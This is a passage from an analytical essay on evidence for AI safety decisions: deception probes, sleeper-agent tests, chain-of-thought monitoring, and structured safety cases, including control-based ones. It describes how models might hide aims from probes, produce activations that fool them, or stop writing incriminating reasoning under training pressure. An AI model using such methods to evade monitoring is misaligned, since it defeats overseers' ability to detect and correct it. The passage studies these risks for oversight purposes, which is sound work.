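Even with better coverage, probes would still depend on behaviour for their labels. To label answers as deceptive, researchers have to instruct a model to lie, or compare what it said with what it had evidently read. They then test the probe against more labels of the same kind. An AUROC of 0.99 therefore describes how well a probe detects deception that people could already recognise, but an overseer wants it to detect deception that people can't. Patching depends on behaviour too, because M in the formula measures the model's output.

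Scientific instruments often start out this way, despite the apparent circularity. People can check a thermometer in melting ice and boiling water, and then trust it at temperatures they cannot check independently. The inference works if the liquid expands in the same regular way throughout. Relying on a deception probe similarly assumes that a model's activations show the same pattern when it lies on instruction and when it hides an aim of its own.

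Researchers can test part of that assumption by planting an aim in a model through training, so they know it is there without waiting for the model to misbehave. The probe for sleeper agents passed a test of this sort. Researchers must still assume that planted aims resemble natural ones, and planting more aims won't establish that. So mechanistic evidence can't replace behavioural evidence, but it can extend it by applying what researchers learned from recognisable deception to cases where behaviour reveals nothing.

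That advantage may shrink once probes have legal consequences, because Goodhart's law applies to a probe's AUROC as well as to a refusal rate. Seth and Sankarapu warn that a developer could train a model to produce activations that satisfy the probe without making the model safer. Barez and colleagues add that capable models might learn to encode information in ways that resist analysis.

### Could an internal finding establish comprehension?

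Suppose researchers find a pattern in the chemistry model's activations that tracks whether a reaction gives off heat. They swap the pattern between two questions, and the model changes its answers about cooling, storage and the risk of explosion as a chemist would expect, even on questions that nobody had written before. This result would rule out many of the mechanisms that Konigsberg argues could have produced the right answers without comprehension.

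On the model-based account of understanding, this would be very strong evidence that the system understands that part of chemistry. On the ability-based account, it would only help predict the model's answers. If understanding also requires experience, it would provide almost no evidence of understanding.

Researchers could also think they have found an internal model that isn't there. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 result that a complex enough method for matching activations to concepts can fit even a randomly initialised network to whatever causal model the researcher has in mind. Researchers therefore need to use simple methods and check them on new cases. Several descriptions of the same mechanism may also fit all the evidence, so two careful teams could disagree about what the model represents.

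Even a convincing demonstration would not tell the laboratory whether to release the model, since understanding doesn't guarantee good conduct.

### Written reasoning

A model's chain of thought is behavioural evidence, because the model outputs it as text, but it has some of the advantages of mechanistic evidence. The model writes it before the answer and may rely on it to reach the answer, so it can contain steps that the answer leaves out. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, for example, GPT-5.2's written reasoning helped expose contamination that its score did not reveal.

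An incriminating passage in a chain of thought can support a presence claim, but a clean one is weaker evidence of absence, since a model can compute things it never writes down. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment by Yin and colleagues in which a probe measured models' inclination to refuse a harmful request. The inclination dropped sharply during the reasoning, before the models began their answers, and nobody could have seen the drop from the output alone.

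Written reasoning may also be getting less informative, since OpenAI found Astra less likely than Sol to write down anything incriminating. If there is a 5% chance that a model has a hidden aim, and the model would reveal such an aim in its reasoning 80% of the time, a clean set of transcripts lowers that chance to about 1%. If the model would reveal it only 40% of the time, the chance falls only to about 3%.

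If a developer penalises incriminating passages in a model's chain of thought during training, the model might learn to stop misbehaving, or only to stop writing about it. The transcripts would look equally clean in both cases, so an overseer needs to know whether the developer used the chain of thought as a training target before deciding how much to trust it.

### Combining the evidence in a safety case

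No single kind of evidence is strong enough for most release decisions, but developers can combine several kinds in a structured argument called a safety case. Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI developers took an interest in them (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026).

A safety case starts with a main claim and divides it into smaller ones until each is narrow enough for evidence to support it. The chemistry laboratory's main claim might be that releasing its model won't give a novice significant help with a chemical weapon. The laboratory could support this by arguing that the model refuses dangerous requests, that a separate filter blocks most of the dangerous answers the model still gives, and that staff would notice and stop a user who got past both. Red-teaming and patching would bear on the first of these smaller claims, tests of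 the filter on the second, and drills with staff on the third. Writing this out lets a critic see which claim has the weakest support and what would follow if it were false.

It also exposes assumptions about how the evidence combines. In an earlier example, ten clean tests reduced the estimated probability of a hidden aim from 5% to 2.6%. If a probe would expose half of the hidden aims that survived those tests, a clean result from it would reduce the figure to about 1.3%. But if the aims that escape the tests also escape the probe, the figure stays at 2.6%. The laboratory would have to argue for one of these assumptions, whereas it could list favourable results without stating either.

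A safety case can sometimes avoid the hardest claim, that the model has no hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu discuss a proposal by Korbak and colleagues for a "control" safety case, which aims to limit the damage whether or not the model has bad aims. The hospital could base one on the proof that its agent's deletions wait for staff to confirm them. It would then have to show that staff read the proposed deletions.

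Seth and Sankarapu reply that control limits risk only while the safeguards hold, whereas laws often concern the model itself. They are right about the safeguards, and a safety case should cover what happens if one fails. Their claim about laws depends on how they read them. For instance, an argument based on control could address both the risk assessments and the mitigations that SB 53 requires.

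The parts of a safety case also stay valid for different lengths of time. Barez and colleagues warn that an explanation confirmed in one version of a model may not hold for the next. If the developer updates the hospital's agent, the hospital will need new tests and probes. The proof that deletions wait for confirmation will still hold as long as nobody has changed the software around the agent.
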